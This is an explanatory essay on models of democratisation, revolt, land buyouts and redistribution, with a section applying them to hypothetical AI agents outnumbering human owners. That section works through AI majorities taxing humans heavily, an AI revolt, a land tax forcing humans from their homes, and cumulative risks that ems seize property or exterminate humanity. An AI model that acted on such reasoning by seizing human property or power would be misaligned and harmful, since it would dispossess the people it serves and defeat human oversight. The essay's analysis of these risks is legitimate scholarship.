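The political scientist Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that owners fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad. Voters set lower taxes on mobile wealth, so people who can take their money or skills to another country have less reason to resist democracy than landowners do.

In the example from the section on voting, the owners receive half of all income in both cases, and the poor choose a tax of 22 percent when the tax base shrinks easily and 89 percent when it shrinks little. Democracy costs the owners 19 percent of their income in the first case and 75 percent in the second. In the one-period model, a coup that destroyed 30 percent of their income would therefore leave them better off in the second case but not in the first.

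Acemoglu and Robinson point out that landowners dominated the elites in the countries where repression lasted longest. By the same logic, they expect democracy to be harder to sustain where natural resources provide much of the national income.

But mobile wealth also makes the vote worth less to the poor. When the tax base shrinks easily, a poor person gets $21,778 under democracy, less than the $22,000 from the 45 percent revolt, so the franchise would not prevent a revolution. That changes if wealth can escape a revolution as well as a tax. If the owners first moved abroad the assets that produce a fifth of national income, the same revolt would leave each poor person with only $17,600, and the poor would be better off not revolting. Boix's argument is therefore strongest for wealth that owners can move at short notice.

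Others doubt that fear of the poor is the main reason why elites accept or resist democracy. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that newly rich groups wanted democracy to protect them from the state. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, propose that the British elite allowed democratisation while it controlled the government because much of the elite gained from it. In their account, politicians who needed more votes had to offer public services instead of private favours. The unrest before the Reform Act of 1832 suggests that threats mattered too. The two explanations are compatible, and Acemoglu and Robinson themselves show that the rich may extend the vote without any threat if they value democracy enough for its own sake.

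### Would anyone join the revolt?

The poor as a group would gain from a revolt when θ > μ, but this doesn't explain why any one of them would take part. In the example, a successful revolt raises every poor person's income by $2,000 a year, whether or not they joined. If joining is dangerous and one more person makes almost no difference, each person does best to let the others fight, which is known as the free-rider problem. If everyone reasons this way, there is no revolt.

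In a master's thesis, *Investigating revolutions in a model of democratization*, Hols (2018) objects that the 2001 version of the theory cannot explain why individuals would rebel, because it includes only costs and benefits that fall on the whole group. The objection is fair, because Acemoglu and Robinson simply assume that a revolution brings private benefits, while their formula gives every poor person the same share.

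In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss rebels who believe in the cause enough to make sacrifices for it, and leaders who pay people to join. They most emphasize exclusion, where only those who took part share the spoils. Suppose that 30 percent of the population joins the revolt in the example and divides the owners' surviving income, while everyone keeps their own. Each rebel gains $33,000 a year and the others gain nothing, so people have a much stronger reason to join. Even then, nobody joins if everyone expects the others to stay at home.

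Some historical cases support this. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land as private property to peasants who cooperated, although its leaders preferred collective farms. One official admitted that if they had stopped giving peasants land, they "would have risked losing their support". Interviews with former guerrillas in Zimbabwe found that many had joined because they expected to gain, especially in local status. In Rwanda in 1994, local officials used cash, drink and the prospect of land to recruit people to kill their Tutsi neighbours. So private rewards can mobilise large numbers of people, but the resulting violence doesn't necessarily serve the poor as a class.

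A difficult free-rider problem acts much like a high cost of revolt, and the book includes it in μ. This keeps the model simple but makes it hard to test. An observer can estimate how much output a civil war would destroy, but can't easily estimate how well millions of people would coordinate. Almost any society without a revolt therefore fits the theory, because one can assume that poor coordination makes μ high.

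The book also treats the poor as a single player, which rules out Macaulay's tactic of giving the vote to some of the excluded to resist the rest. A later chapter adds a middle class to allow for this tactic. Another extension replaces rich and poor with two ethnic groups, one of which rules and taxes the other for its own benefit. The rulers still struggle to make credible promises, but inequality no longer has a simple effect. If the ruling group's income shifts towards its richest members, who set the tax, they want a lower tax because they now pay more of it themselves. The excluded group then has less reason to revolt, even though the society has become more unequal.

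Hols also objects that a revolution in the model never leads directly to democracy. Instead, the poor seize everything, share it equally and keep it forever. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that most revolutions are not so egalitarian, but reply that they need revolution only as a threat that limits what the rich can do. But the size of that threat depends on what the poor expect to happen afterwards. If they expected a revolt to bring an ordinary democracy with a 44 percent tax, each of them could hope for $23,556 less the damage. A revolt would then leave them better off only if it destroyed less than about 15 percent of income, compared with 50 percent in the original model. The rich therefore face much less danger from a poor majority that expects to tax them after a revolt than from one that expects to take everything, and have less reason to make concessions to it.

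## Models of buying owners out versus seizing what they own

In the models of revolt, a poor majority that wins takes everything without paying for it. Yet governments with the power to seize land have often paid something for it. The usual explanation is that seizure is costly and may fail, so a majority can be better off paying owners to give up their property without resisting.

### The range of possible prices

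In a simple bargaining model, an asset is worth V to whoever holds it. If the majority tries to seize it, the owners keep it with probability p. The fight costs the owners c₁ and the majority c₂. The attempt also costs the majority L in lost output, perhaps because managers leave or fields go unplanted.

Owners can expect pV − c₁ from a fight, so they accept any price above that. The majority can expect (1 − p)V − c₂ − L. Buying at a price x leaves it with V − x, which is better as long as x is below

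pV + c₂ + L.

Let V = 100, p = 0.2, c₁ = 5, c₂ = 10 and L = 15. The owners then accept anything above 15, and the majority pays up to 45. The difference of 30 is the total waste that a deal avoids. If the two sides split this saving equally, the price is 30, less than a third of V, so this buyout is also largely an expropriation. The majority would pay the full 100 only if its losses from a seizure, c₂ + L, were at least 80.

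The price falls towards zero as the owners' chances and the costs of a fight shrink:

| p | c₁ | c₂ | L | Least the owners accept | Most the majority pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Owners who are certain to lose may still be paid something. With p = 0 and the costs in the top row, the majority would pay up to 25 to avoid the fight and the lost output. These owners would accept a price close to zero, so the price depends entirely on how well each side bargains. Binswanger and Deininger (1997) give reasons to expect the poor to bargain badly in *Explaining Agricultural and Agrarian Policies*. The poor are more afraid of risk and probably more impatient. Small farmers also live far apart and find it hard to organise, while rural elites are fewer, richer and better informed.

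Owners can also deliberately make seizure less attractive. Conning and Robinson (2001), in *Land Reform and the Political Organization of Agriculture*, model landlords who expect an election in which parties compete by offering land reform. Peasants who rent land learn to run a farm and may acquire squatters' rights, so they gain more from a reform and the parties offer a larger one. Landlords may therefore rent out less land, even if renting would be more productive.

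Conning and Robinson use this to explain why tenants farmed less than 12 percent of cultivated land in Latin America in 1970, although a few people owned most of it. In Japan, Korea and Taiwan, the figure was close to or above 50 percent before reform. Landlords there had not expected to lose their land, because reform followed actual or threatened invasion. Their tenants already knew how to farm the land. In the price model, L was low in East Asia and high in Latin America, partly because Latin American landlords had kept it high.

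### Why a bargain may fail

Any price between 15 and 45 is better for both sides than a fight. The political Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is costless, people will agree on efficient policies regardless of who has the power, which here would mean agreeing on a price. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that such agreements can fail because nobody can force whoever controls the state to keep a promise. A court can make a company pay its debts, but a majority that owes money to former landlords also makes the laws and commands the police.

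Suppose the majority has only 8 in cash and offers bonds for the rest. Once it has the land, the owners have little left to fight with, and it will honour the bonds only as long as default would cost it more. If default would cost it 5 in lost credit, the bonds are worth at most 5, whatever their face value. The whole offer is then worth at most 13, so the owners fight, because they can expect 15 from a fight. In the previous section, the franchise solved a similar problem by giving the poor the power to enforce the promise, but a buyout usually takes power away from the people who are owed money.

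Full payment in cash is safer for the owners, but the majority could still tax the money away the following year. The majority also runs a risk, since the owners could spend the money on a coup to get the asset back.

Owners who expect to become weaker may fight early. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance next year, and the asset is worth 100, of which 10 is this year's income. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 to them. If they wait, they keep the 10 and bargain next year over an asset worth 90, for which the majority would concede at most 0.2 × 90 + 10 + 15 = 43. Waiting would therefore give them at most 53, so they fight now. To prevent this, the majority would have to promise more than 43 for next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

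A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem*, by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, supports the general argument. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if they had to redistribute political power to use them.

Bargains can also fail because owners know more about their own strength than the majority does. Suppose a quarter of owners are strong, with a 60 percent chance of winning a fight, and the rest are weak, with a 20 percent chance. Strong owners would accept 55 and weak ones 15, but all have reason to claim to be strong. If the majority offers 55, everyone accepts and it gains 45. If it offers 15, it gains 85 from the weak owners but only 15 from the strong ones, who refuse and fight. The low offer gains 67.5 on average, so the majority does better to make it, even though it leads to a fight in a quarter of cases. If the majority knew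 which owners were strong, it would offer them 55 and avoid the fight.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of cash or credit, which can prevent even an ordinary sale. Small farms are often more productive than large ones. Banerjee reports in *Prospects and Strategies for Land Reform* that the largest farms in Punjab, Pakistan, produce less than 40 percent as much per unit of land as farms in the second-smallest size group. The economist Debraj Ray asks in his textbook why, if this is so, the rich don't often sell land to the poor.

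Expensive credit is a plausible answer. In the earlier example, land that yielded 100 a year sold for 2,000. A landless family might get 200 a year from the same land. But if lenders charge 12 percent to people without collateral, interest on the full price is 240 a year, so the family cannot buy the land even though it would be more productive than the current owner.

Moene (1992), however, finds in *Poverty and Landownership* that a more equal distribution of land reduces poverty where fertile land is scarce but not where it is abundant. A poor majority in a country with plenty of fertile land would therefore have less reason to buy out landowners.

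### Who pays

The people who receive the land can pay for it out of what they grow. If the state can borrow at 5 percent, it can lend the family the 2,000 and charge 100 a year in interest. The family keeps the other 100, and taxpayers lose nothing unless the family defaults.

Taxpayers can also fund the buyout. *Reforming Property Rights in Land* (Bell 1990) weighs the political case for paying close to fair market value against the burden on the public budget. Owners bear part of that burden because they pay taxes too. If they receive half of all income and a flat income tax funds the purchase price of 30, they pay 15 of it, so they are only 15 better off than if they had received no compensation.

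A tax-funded buyout can also divide the majority. Urban workers pay for land that others receive, so they may prefer seizure, unless they fear it would reduce the harvest and raise food prices. Governments have an incentive to hide who pays. Binswanger and Deininger argue that transfers are politically easier when no money visibly changes hands, which is why governments often support farmers through tariffs and price controls, even though direct payments would waste less. A government might likewise compensate landlords with a protected market or a tax exemption.

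Foreign governments may help fund a buyout if they fear a revolution. Conning and Robinson note that military strategists made land reform central to counterinsurgency plans in countries from Vietnam to El Salvador. In the price model, a foreign grant of 20, given only if there is a deal, raises the most the majority will pay from 45 to 65. A loan of 20 on ordinary terms leaves the maximum at 45, because taxpayers must repay it. But the loan lets the majority pay the owners in cash, so the lender bears the risk of default instead of the owners.

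Inflation can shift the cost of a buyout onto the owners. Suppose they accept bonds that pay 30 after ten years and nothing before then. If prices rise by 15 percent a year, the 30 will buy only what 7.4 buys today. Owners who foresee this will refuse the bonds, because they could expect 15 from a fight. The government can save money this way only if the owners don't foresee the inflation or are too weak to refuse.

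### Giving up some land to keep the rest

Landlords may also give land away if this makes their remaining land safer. *Production, Appropriation, and Land Reform* (Grossman 1994) models peasants who can spend their time either producing or taking what the landlords have. Peasants who own more land have more productive work to do, so they spend less time taking from landlords.

Suppose a landlord with 100 acres loses 30 percent of the income to theft and squatting, which leaves the income of 70 acres. A small reform that gives away 10 acres and cuts the losses to 15 percent would benefit the landlord, who would keep the income of 76.5 acres. A larger reform that gives away 30 acres and cuts the losses to 5 percent would not, because it would leave the income of only 66.5 acres.

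Timing matters as well, because a reform that satisfies the peasants may provoke the landlords. In Horowitz (1993), *Time paths of land reform*, either class may revolt, and the amount of land that would provoke it to revolt changes over time. A plan is safe if it provokes neither class at any stage. In the basic version of the model, there is exactly one safe plan for any given odds of each class winning a conflict.

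Horowitz also finds that reform perpetuates itself, and the price model suggests one way this could happen. Suppose that giving up half the land also halves the owners' chance of winning a fight, from 20 to 10 percent. The least they would accept for the other half then falls from 5 to 0, so the majority has good reason to seek more land.

Reform in stages can also go wrong if the government promises much more than it delivers. Spain passed a land reform law in September 1932 that, by one estimate, affected 47 percent of the cultivated land in the province of Córdoba, but only 211 landless families there had received land by the end of 1933. In *Land Reform and Peasant Revolution*, Domenech and Herreros used monthly records from towns in Córdoba and Jaén and found that people who stood to benefit went on strike more often during this first phase. They found some evidence that transferring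 land reduced strikes, but only in towns that a noble family had long dominated. They conclude that faster redistribution would have reduced conflict. Labourers were also freer to organise after Spain became a democracy in 1931, so slow reform probably explains only some of the strikes.

### Rulers who take land and give it away

An autocrat may redistribute land to stay in power, whether or not this helps the poor. *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) models a ruler who faces a democratic opposition. Income is proportional to land. The ruler levies no tax, whereas a democracy would tax income at 100 percent and share the revenue equally.

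Suppose that the average holding is 10 units. A peasant with 4 would gain 6 from democracy, and a landlord with 30 would lose 20. If the ruler gives 3 units to the peasant, the peasant has only 3 to gain. If the landlord gets them instead, the landlord has 23 to lose. Either gift changes one person's stake by 3 units, so the ruler's choice depends on how the gift affects everyone else.

In the model, people also feel loyal or hostile to the ruler, and they influence others in their own group. A group is more united when its members own similar amounts of land. The ruler therefore gives land to the smallest landowners in the elite, to unite supporters, and to the largest landholders among the peasants, to divide the opposition. A ruler who also confiscates land may take it from the richest landlords and the poorest peasants and give it to people in between. The elite is more likely to receive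 land if the country starts out more unequal.

Bandiera and Levy (2004) show in *Robin Hood's compromise* that moving land from the very rich to the rich can raise productivity and make rural workers better off, though it reduces inequality less than giving land to the poor.

Davies and colleagues find that weak rulers carry out the largest land reforms. A ruler who loses power ends up with the average income, like everyone else. One who expects this to happen with probability π therefore gives up only 1 − π in expected income for each unit of land given away, or 0.9 if the chance of losing power is 10 percent and 0.1 if it is 90 percent. The model leaves out compensation, but similar reasoning suggests that weak rulers have less reason to pay for land, because much of the output lost through seizure would be lost later, when somebody else may be in power.

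These results assume that the landed elite supports the ruler. If the two are rivals, the ruler has a stronger motive to take land from the elite and give it to the poor. Davies and colleagues compared local voting results in Zimbabwe from 2000 to 2018. Support for the ruling party, ZANU, grew by more than the median in about 90 percent of the rural wards where the government had redistributed more than a quarter of the land. The land may have won votes, but the party may also have chosen wards where its support was already growing.

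In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022), Davies and colleagues extend the argument to any elected incumbent party with a more egalitarian challenger. They observe that democracies usually tax incomes every year and leave wealth mostly alone, because redistribution of wealth is easier to block. People who have received land or another asset from the incumbent therefore stand to lose if the challenger wins and taxes the income from it. Yearly cash payments would win less loyalty if voters expected the challenger to pay them at least as much.

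## The models applied to poor AI agents and rich human owners

The models of voting, revolt and buyouts describe poor people, but their formulas contain only shares, costs and probabilities, so they can also describe poor AI agents. Nobody knows how many agents a future economy would contain or how much humans would own in it, so the numbers in this section are only illustrations. Suppose that 8 billion humans live alongside 8 trillion AI agents, each earning a subsistence income of $1,000 a year, which just pays for its hardware and energy. The owners' share of the population, δ, is then about 0.1 percent. Humans average $1 million a year each if they receive half of all income, and about $52,600 if they receive a twentieth.

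### Votes for 8 trillion agents

If every human and every agent votes on a flat tax, and the waste is C = τ²/2 as before, the agents choose a rate of (θ − δ)/(1 − δ), which is almost exactly θ because δ is so small. The tax is about 50 percent if humans receive half of income and about 5 percent if they receive a twentieth.

If N is the number of agents per human, the same formula becomes

τ = θ − (1 − θ)/N.

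The size of the AI population affects only the last term, which soon becomes tiny:

| AI agents | Agents per human (N) | Tax if θ = 0.05 | Tax if θ = 0.5 | Tax if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 10 | 0% | 45.0% | 89.0% |
| 800 billion | 100 | 4.1% | 49.5% | 89.9% |
| 8 trillion | 1,000 | 4.9% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 8 quadrillion | 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

The zero appears because humans with a twentieth of income would then be poorer than the average agent. Increasing the number of agents from 8 trillion to 8 quadrillion raises the tax rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Extra agents could still affect the rate indirectly by changing humans' share of income.

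When humans receive half of income, the 50 percent tax raises each agent's income from $1,000 to $1,249 and cuts each human's from $1 million to about $501,000. When humans receive a twentieth of income, each human loses about $2,500 a year and each agent gains $1.27.

The second tax is low because the agents would pay most of it themselves. If they could tax property income separately, they would lose that reason for restraint, and under the same waste formula a 100 percent rate would raise the most money. Half of the property income would be wasted, and each agent would get about $26 a year from the rest. The owners' small share of income therefore limits what a majority can gain from them, but it protects them only if everyone has to pay the same tax.

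### When a revolt would pay

The revolt formula doesn't depend on the number of agents. Agents gain from a revolt if θ is greater than μ, so it must destroy less than half of output in the first case and less than a twentieth in the second. If it destroys 10 percent, each agent ends up with $1,800 in the first case and $947 in the second. An agent with $947 can't pay its running costs, so some agents would have to shut down.

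Giving the agents the vote makes a revolt less attractive only if they can gain much by voting. In the first case, agents who could vote for the flat tax would gain from a revolt only if it destroyed less than about 37.5 percent of output. In the second, having the vote lowers that threshold only from 5 to 4.9 percent.

AIs might lose little by revolting, because the economy wouldn't depend on work by humans who only own things. They would lose more if, as Hanson and Assadi argue, they depended on the same property system as humans. In a passage quoted by Caplan (2016), Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom younger people don't kill and rob. Ems would retire too, and would be vulnerable in similar ways. But Hanson acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because young people expect to become old, whereas ems don't expect to become human.

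### How large the human share might be

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that owners of capital could eventually receive nearly all income. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. They say it stayed there because capital needs workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. Once robots can do the work, additional capital stays useful without more workers, and the owners' share rises towards 100 percent. If humans owned all the capital, AI voters in the simple model would want a tax close to 100 percent.

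Caplan summed up a similar forecast by Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing abundance. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* replied that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which was Karl Marx's forecast.

Trammell and Patel assume that machines can make everything people want, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. They also treat robots as capital, so their capital share is not the same as θ. They count a robot's electricity as a cost, like fuel for a truck, whereas here it is the agent's subsistence. In the first example, humans receive $8 quadrillion a year and the agents spend another $8 quadrillion on staying switched on. Humans therefore receive 100 percent of net income if we count the agents as equipment, but 50 percent if we count them as workers. The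 flat-tax model gives very different tax rates for the two figures, although the economy is the same.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), doubts that capital's share would reach 100 percent. He points out that investors add capital only while its return, after wear and obsolescence, exceeds the 3 to 5 percent a year they want as compensation for waiting to spend their money. Scarce land could push the return below that level, and so could rapid progress, which makes last year's machines obsolete. Capital's share might then settle at 60, 70 or 80 percent. A θ in that range would still mean very high taxes under AI majority rule.

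A high capital share also doesn't guarantee a high human share. One reader objected to Trammell and Patel that AIs would probably end up owning the capital themselves, which is also the conclusion of the argument that competition would dilute human ownership. Most humans wouldn't necessarily be rich, either. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of households' public stock, and the bottom half own 1 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes ownership of AI services as even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. If 80 million humans owned everything, the agents' preferred tax would hardly change, but the other 7.9 billion humans would have good reason to vote with the agents.

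How much the agents could collect depends on whether owners can move their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile, because owners can invest each year's profits in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the investor redirects all profits to the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5 percent annual return, or in less than a year at 100 percent. Agents who voted in only one country would therefore have to keep taxes low to stop capital from leaving, while a worldwide AI electorate would face much less of this risk.

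Land and other natural resources can't move. They now bring in about 5 percent of world income, but Trammell and Patel think their share could approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the planet. In that case, agents who owned no land would have almost no economic reason to tax it at less than 100 percent.

### A land tax that humans cannot pay

AI voters could use such a tax to drive humans out of their homes without formally confiscating anything. Suppose a flat would rent for $20,000 a year as a home and $200,000 as space for several hundred server racks. If the tax takes the full rent from the most profitable use, the flat's human owner has to pay $200,000 a year to stay. A human with an income of $1 million a year can afford this, but one with $52,600 has to leave. Selling the flat brings in almost nothing, because the tax would take everything a buyer could earn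 from it.

Humans might be able to pay from other investments, since their shares would grow in value with the AI economy. That works if their income from shares keeps up with land rents and voters don't tax the shares as well. Trammell and Patel also note that a land tax can't exceed the rent, because otherwise nobody would want to own the land. At today's resource share, this limits the revenue to about 5 percent of income. Even with total revenue limited, some people might be unable to afford anywhere to live.

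A more hopeful argument is that agents who taxed away all of one group's wealth would set a precedent that others could use against them. Secure property can suit everyone if nobody knows who will hold power next and everyone gains from investment and trade. An older AI model that expects to become obsolete might well think this way. However, the agents could try to limit the precedent to humans, who are easy to tell apart from them, so the argument is convincing only if agents doubt that this would work.

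### Transfers that pay for more copies

In the voting example, the tax left each agent with $1,249, which is $249 more than it needs. If agents or their employers spend the surplus on copies, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Suppose for simplicity that total wages stay the same. The transfers then support about 2 trillion more agents, and income per agent falls back to $1,000, while humans have still lost half their income.

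Shulman and Bostrom (2020) conclude in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that Malthusian growth would make claims to transfers "effectively insatiable". The transfers would also be hard to withdraw, because by then 2 trillion agents would depend on them to keep running.

A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, has the same problem. A budget of $80 trillion a year would give 8 billion humans $10,000 each. If 8 trillion agents also qualified, everyone would get about $10. Shulman and Bostrom note that allocating the money by how much each recipient would benefit would favour the agents even more, because the same sum might keep a digital mind alive for a year but a human for only a day.

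This outcome depends on somebody wanting more copies. In a comment on Caplan's second post about Hanson's book, Bill Woolsey pointed out that human populations grew because people had a biological drive to reproduce, and asked why ems would want as many ems as possible. Most ems might prefer to spend a transfer on leisure or on running faster. But a few lineages that spent everything on copying themselves could soon outnumber the rest, unless the law prevented it.

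### The claims of a digital majority

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds greatly outnumbered humans, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfers and "the system of property rights". They compare three ways to divide the world's resources. Humans could get everything, digital minds could get everything, or digital minds could get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who wanted the greatest total welfare would find the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as getting everything themselves, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

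For 0.01 percent of total income to provide every human with $50,000 a year, total income would have to be $4 quintillion a year. At $1,000 each, that could support about 4 quadrillion agents. If the agents seized the humans' share, each agent would gain 10 cents a year, and the agents would lose overall if the seizure destroyed more than 0.01 percent of output. This makes the compromise look fairly stable. However, the humans' share could also pay for 400 billion more agents, and a majority that valued new copies for their own sake might not consider that trivial.

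Shulman and Bostrom see stability as the harder problem, since the digital minds could break the deal later. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives, want to uphold the arrangement, and would pass this preference on to the successors they design. This would solve the commitment problem by choosing what the voters want, but it raises the question of whether engineered consent counts. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway, and might be able to do so without causing inner conflict.

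They also consider limiting how many copies of agents can be made. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, they write, societies would probably restrict reproduction to stop welfare systems from going bankrupt. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or apply for a permit under a quota. Applying the same rules to agents would keep transfers from being used up by new copies.

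Voting could work similarly, with an original and its copies sharing one vote. If the 8 trillion agents were all copies of a few hundred originals, they would have a few hundred votes against humans' 8 billion. The median voter would then be a human, though quite possibly one who owned little capital and wanted to tax those who owned a lot.

Sharing a vote would be hard on copies that wanted to live independently. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) considers a being that can divide and merge at will. If each copy got a full share, the being could divide just before an election and choose the winner. But if all the copies had to split one share, those that stayed separate would be poor and underrepresented, and merging might be like dying. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons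 such a system contains.

Refusing agents the vote would avoid the counting problem, but it might wrong them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this argument about Emma, an imagined brain emulation with humanlike abilities who has no say over the rules she lives under. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a case for giving digital people the right to own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier. Meanwhile, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar.

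### Risk over many AI generations

Even if AI agents would usually leave human property alone, fast-living agents would have many chances to change their minds. Caplan raises this objection to Hanson. If each em generation has a 0.5 percent risk of taking human property, and 100 or so generations pass in one human year, the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40 percent, after one year and 63 percent after two.

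The result depends on the number of generations. Ems that run at a thousand times human speed live through a thousand years in one human year. If a generation lasts 25 of those years, only 40 generations pass, and the risk is 18 percent. Caplan's figure fits Hanson's scenario better if, as he puts it, "millennia" pass in a year.

The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, so one generation's good behaviour is no evidence about the next. Suppose instead that there is a 99 percent chance that ems are harmless in every generation and a 1 percent chance that they are hostile. If they are hostile, each generation has a 50 percent chance of seizing human property. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 1 percent, because it can't exceed the chance that ems are hostile.

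Risk could also grow with each generation. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects this because he thinks ems would soon develop a separate identity and lose their ties to humans. If the risk per generation started at 0.5 percent and doubled every 20 generations, the total over 100 generations would be about 96 percent, so the 40 percent figure is only one point in a very wide range.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic and answered only that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan responded by asking whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. After their public debate that October, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

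Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks people would copy the most docile workers, so ems would pose no serious threat even in the long run. Docile agents might not vote for high taxes either. But the selection for docility would have to keep working as agents made new agents, and after the first few generations, humans might no longer be doing the selecting.

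## Cross-country statistics on democracy, inequality and redistribution

The tax rates predicted for AI voters come from models that economists designed to explain human democracies. Those models predict that a democracy will redistribute more the further the median voter's income falls below the average. After four decades of tests, the evidence for this is weak. There is better evidence that democracy raises taxes, but much less agreement about whether fear of the poor produces democracy.

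### Tests within the United States

Meltzer and Richard tested their model in 1983 on about forty years of US data. They treated the person with the median income as the decisive voter, and counted schools, health care and fire protection as redistribution along with cash payments. This spending grew from $10 billion to more than $350 billion, or from 12 to 22 percent of total income. It rose and fell with the ratio of mean to median income. They thought this ratio explained much of the long-run growth and a considerable part of the yearly variation.

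One country's history is weak evidence, because many other things changed over those forty years. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?*, compared US states from 1979 to 1991. If the median voter model is right, a state should spend a larger share of income on redistribution as its incomes become more unequal. They found little evidence of this, whichever statistical technique they used. But the effect is hard to detect among states, because rich residents can easily move to another one.

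Another possible explanation is that these tests mix up two kinds of inequality. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, separated income from work and income from capital, using a household survey in which most families had no capital income. States where capital income became more unequal collected slightly less tax, with a one-standard-deviation increase in this inequality associated with a fall in revenue of 0.14 percent of the state's economy. Luo argues that capital income is difficult to tax and that people who have a lot of it do less taxable work, so the median voter gains less from a tax on wages. But this would not protect people who live on capital income if voters found a way to tax it.

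### Income before and after tax

Comparisons between countries are harder because redistribution changes the inequality that is supposed to explain it. Suppose two countries have the same earnings inequality, but only one taxes the rich heavily. If a researcher measures incomes after tax, the one with heavy taxes looks more equal, and equality seems to cause redistribution.

Milanovic (2000), in *The Median Voter Hypothesis, Income Inequality and Income Redistribution*, argued that nobody had tested the theory properly because they lacked data on incomes before taxes and transfers. The Luxembourg Income Study, which puts household surveys from different countries on a common basis, made this possible for 24 democracies. The more unequal ones did redistribute more. The evidence was much weaker for the theory's other claim, that the middle class votes for redistribution because it gains from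 it. Middle-income groups gained more from redistribution in more unequal countries, but this pattern almost disappeared when pensions were excluded.

Pensions complicate these comparisons because a retired teacher with no earnings counts as very poor before transfers. A generous state pension can also lead people to save less for old age, which makes incomes before transfers more unequal. Pensions may therefore increase both measured inequality before transfers and measured redistribution, even if poor voters never demanded anything from the rich.

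Researchers also disagree about what counts as more redistribution. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. Suppose taxes and transfers reduce it from 50 to 40 in one country and from 30 to 22 in another. The more unequal country redistributes more in points (10 against 8) but less in proportion (20 percent against 27). Luebker (2012), in *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty*, argues that the proportional measure is the one that fits Meltzer and Richard's theory.

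### Which gap matters

A country can be more unequal without its median voter being any poorer relative to the average. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, give an example with two societies, each divided into three equal-sized groups. The groups have incomes of 2, 3 and 7 in the first society and 0, 4 and 8 in the second, so the average is 4 in both. With the waste formula from the earlier examples, the median voter in the first society, who has 3, wants a tax of 25 percent. The second society is much more unequal, with a Gini of 44 against 28, but its median voter already has the average income and wants no tax.

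*One Dollar, One Vote* (Karabarbounis 2010) describes real countries that differ in a similar way. In the early 1980s, Sweden and the United States had almost identical Gini coefficients before taxes and transfers, 46.3 and 46.4. But a worker at the 90th percentile of pay earned 3.79 times as much as one at the 10th percentile in the United States, and only 2.05 times as much in Sweden.

Karabarbounis therefore measured the earnings of a poor, a median and a rich worker, each divided by average earnings, and used all three measures at once. He compared social spending in each of 14 rich democracies with that country's earnings figures from the previous period, using three-year averages from 1975 to 2001. Spending rose when the median worker became poorer relative to the average, as Meltzer and Richard predicted. But it fell when the poor worker became poorer relative to the average, and usually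 also when the rich worker became richer. The effect of the median worker's earnings disappeared when he left out the other two measures, which may be why earlier studies had missed it.

Karabarbounis interprets the results to mean that each group pulls policy towards what it wants and has more influence as its income rises, partly because richer people take part in politics more. A growing gap between rich and poor can then reduce redistribution, because the people who most want it lose influence. Consistent with this, Márquez Romo and Marcos-Marné find in *Rising inequality undermines policy-makers’ support for redistribution in Latin America* that governing elites there favour redistribution less as inequality grows. Karabarbounis's interpretation is a less certain guide to how voters would treat rentiers, because the data cover the pay of full-time workers and leave out people who live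 on dividends.

The median voter may be powerful and still not use that power to help the poor. *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution* (Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang, 2024) finds that inequality had only a modest effect on redistribution, and that taxes and transfers offset changes in market income most for the middle fifth of the population. The paper refers to a "greedy median voter". The economist George Stigler called this pattern Director's Law, after his colleague Aaron Director, who thought democracies take from both the rich and the poor to benefit the middle class.

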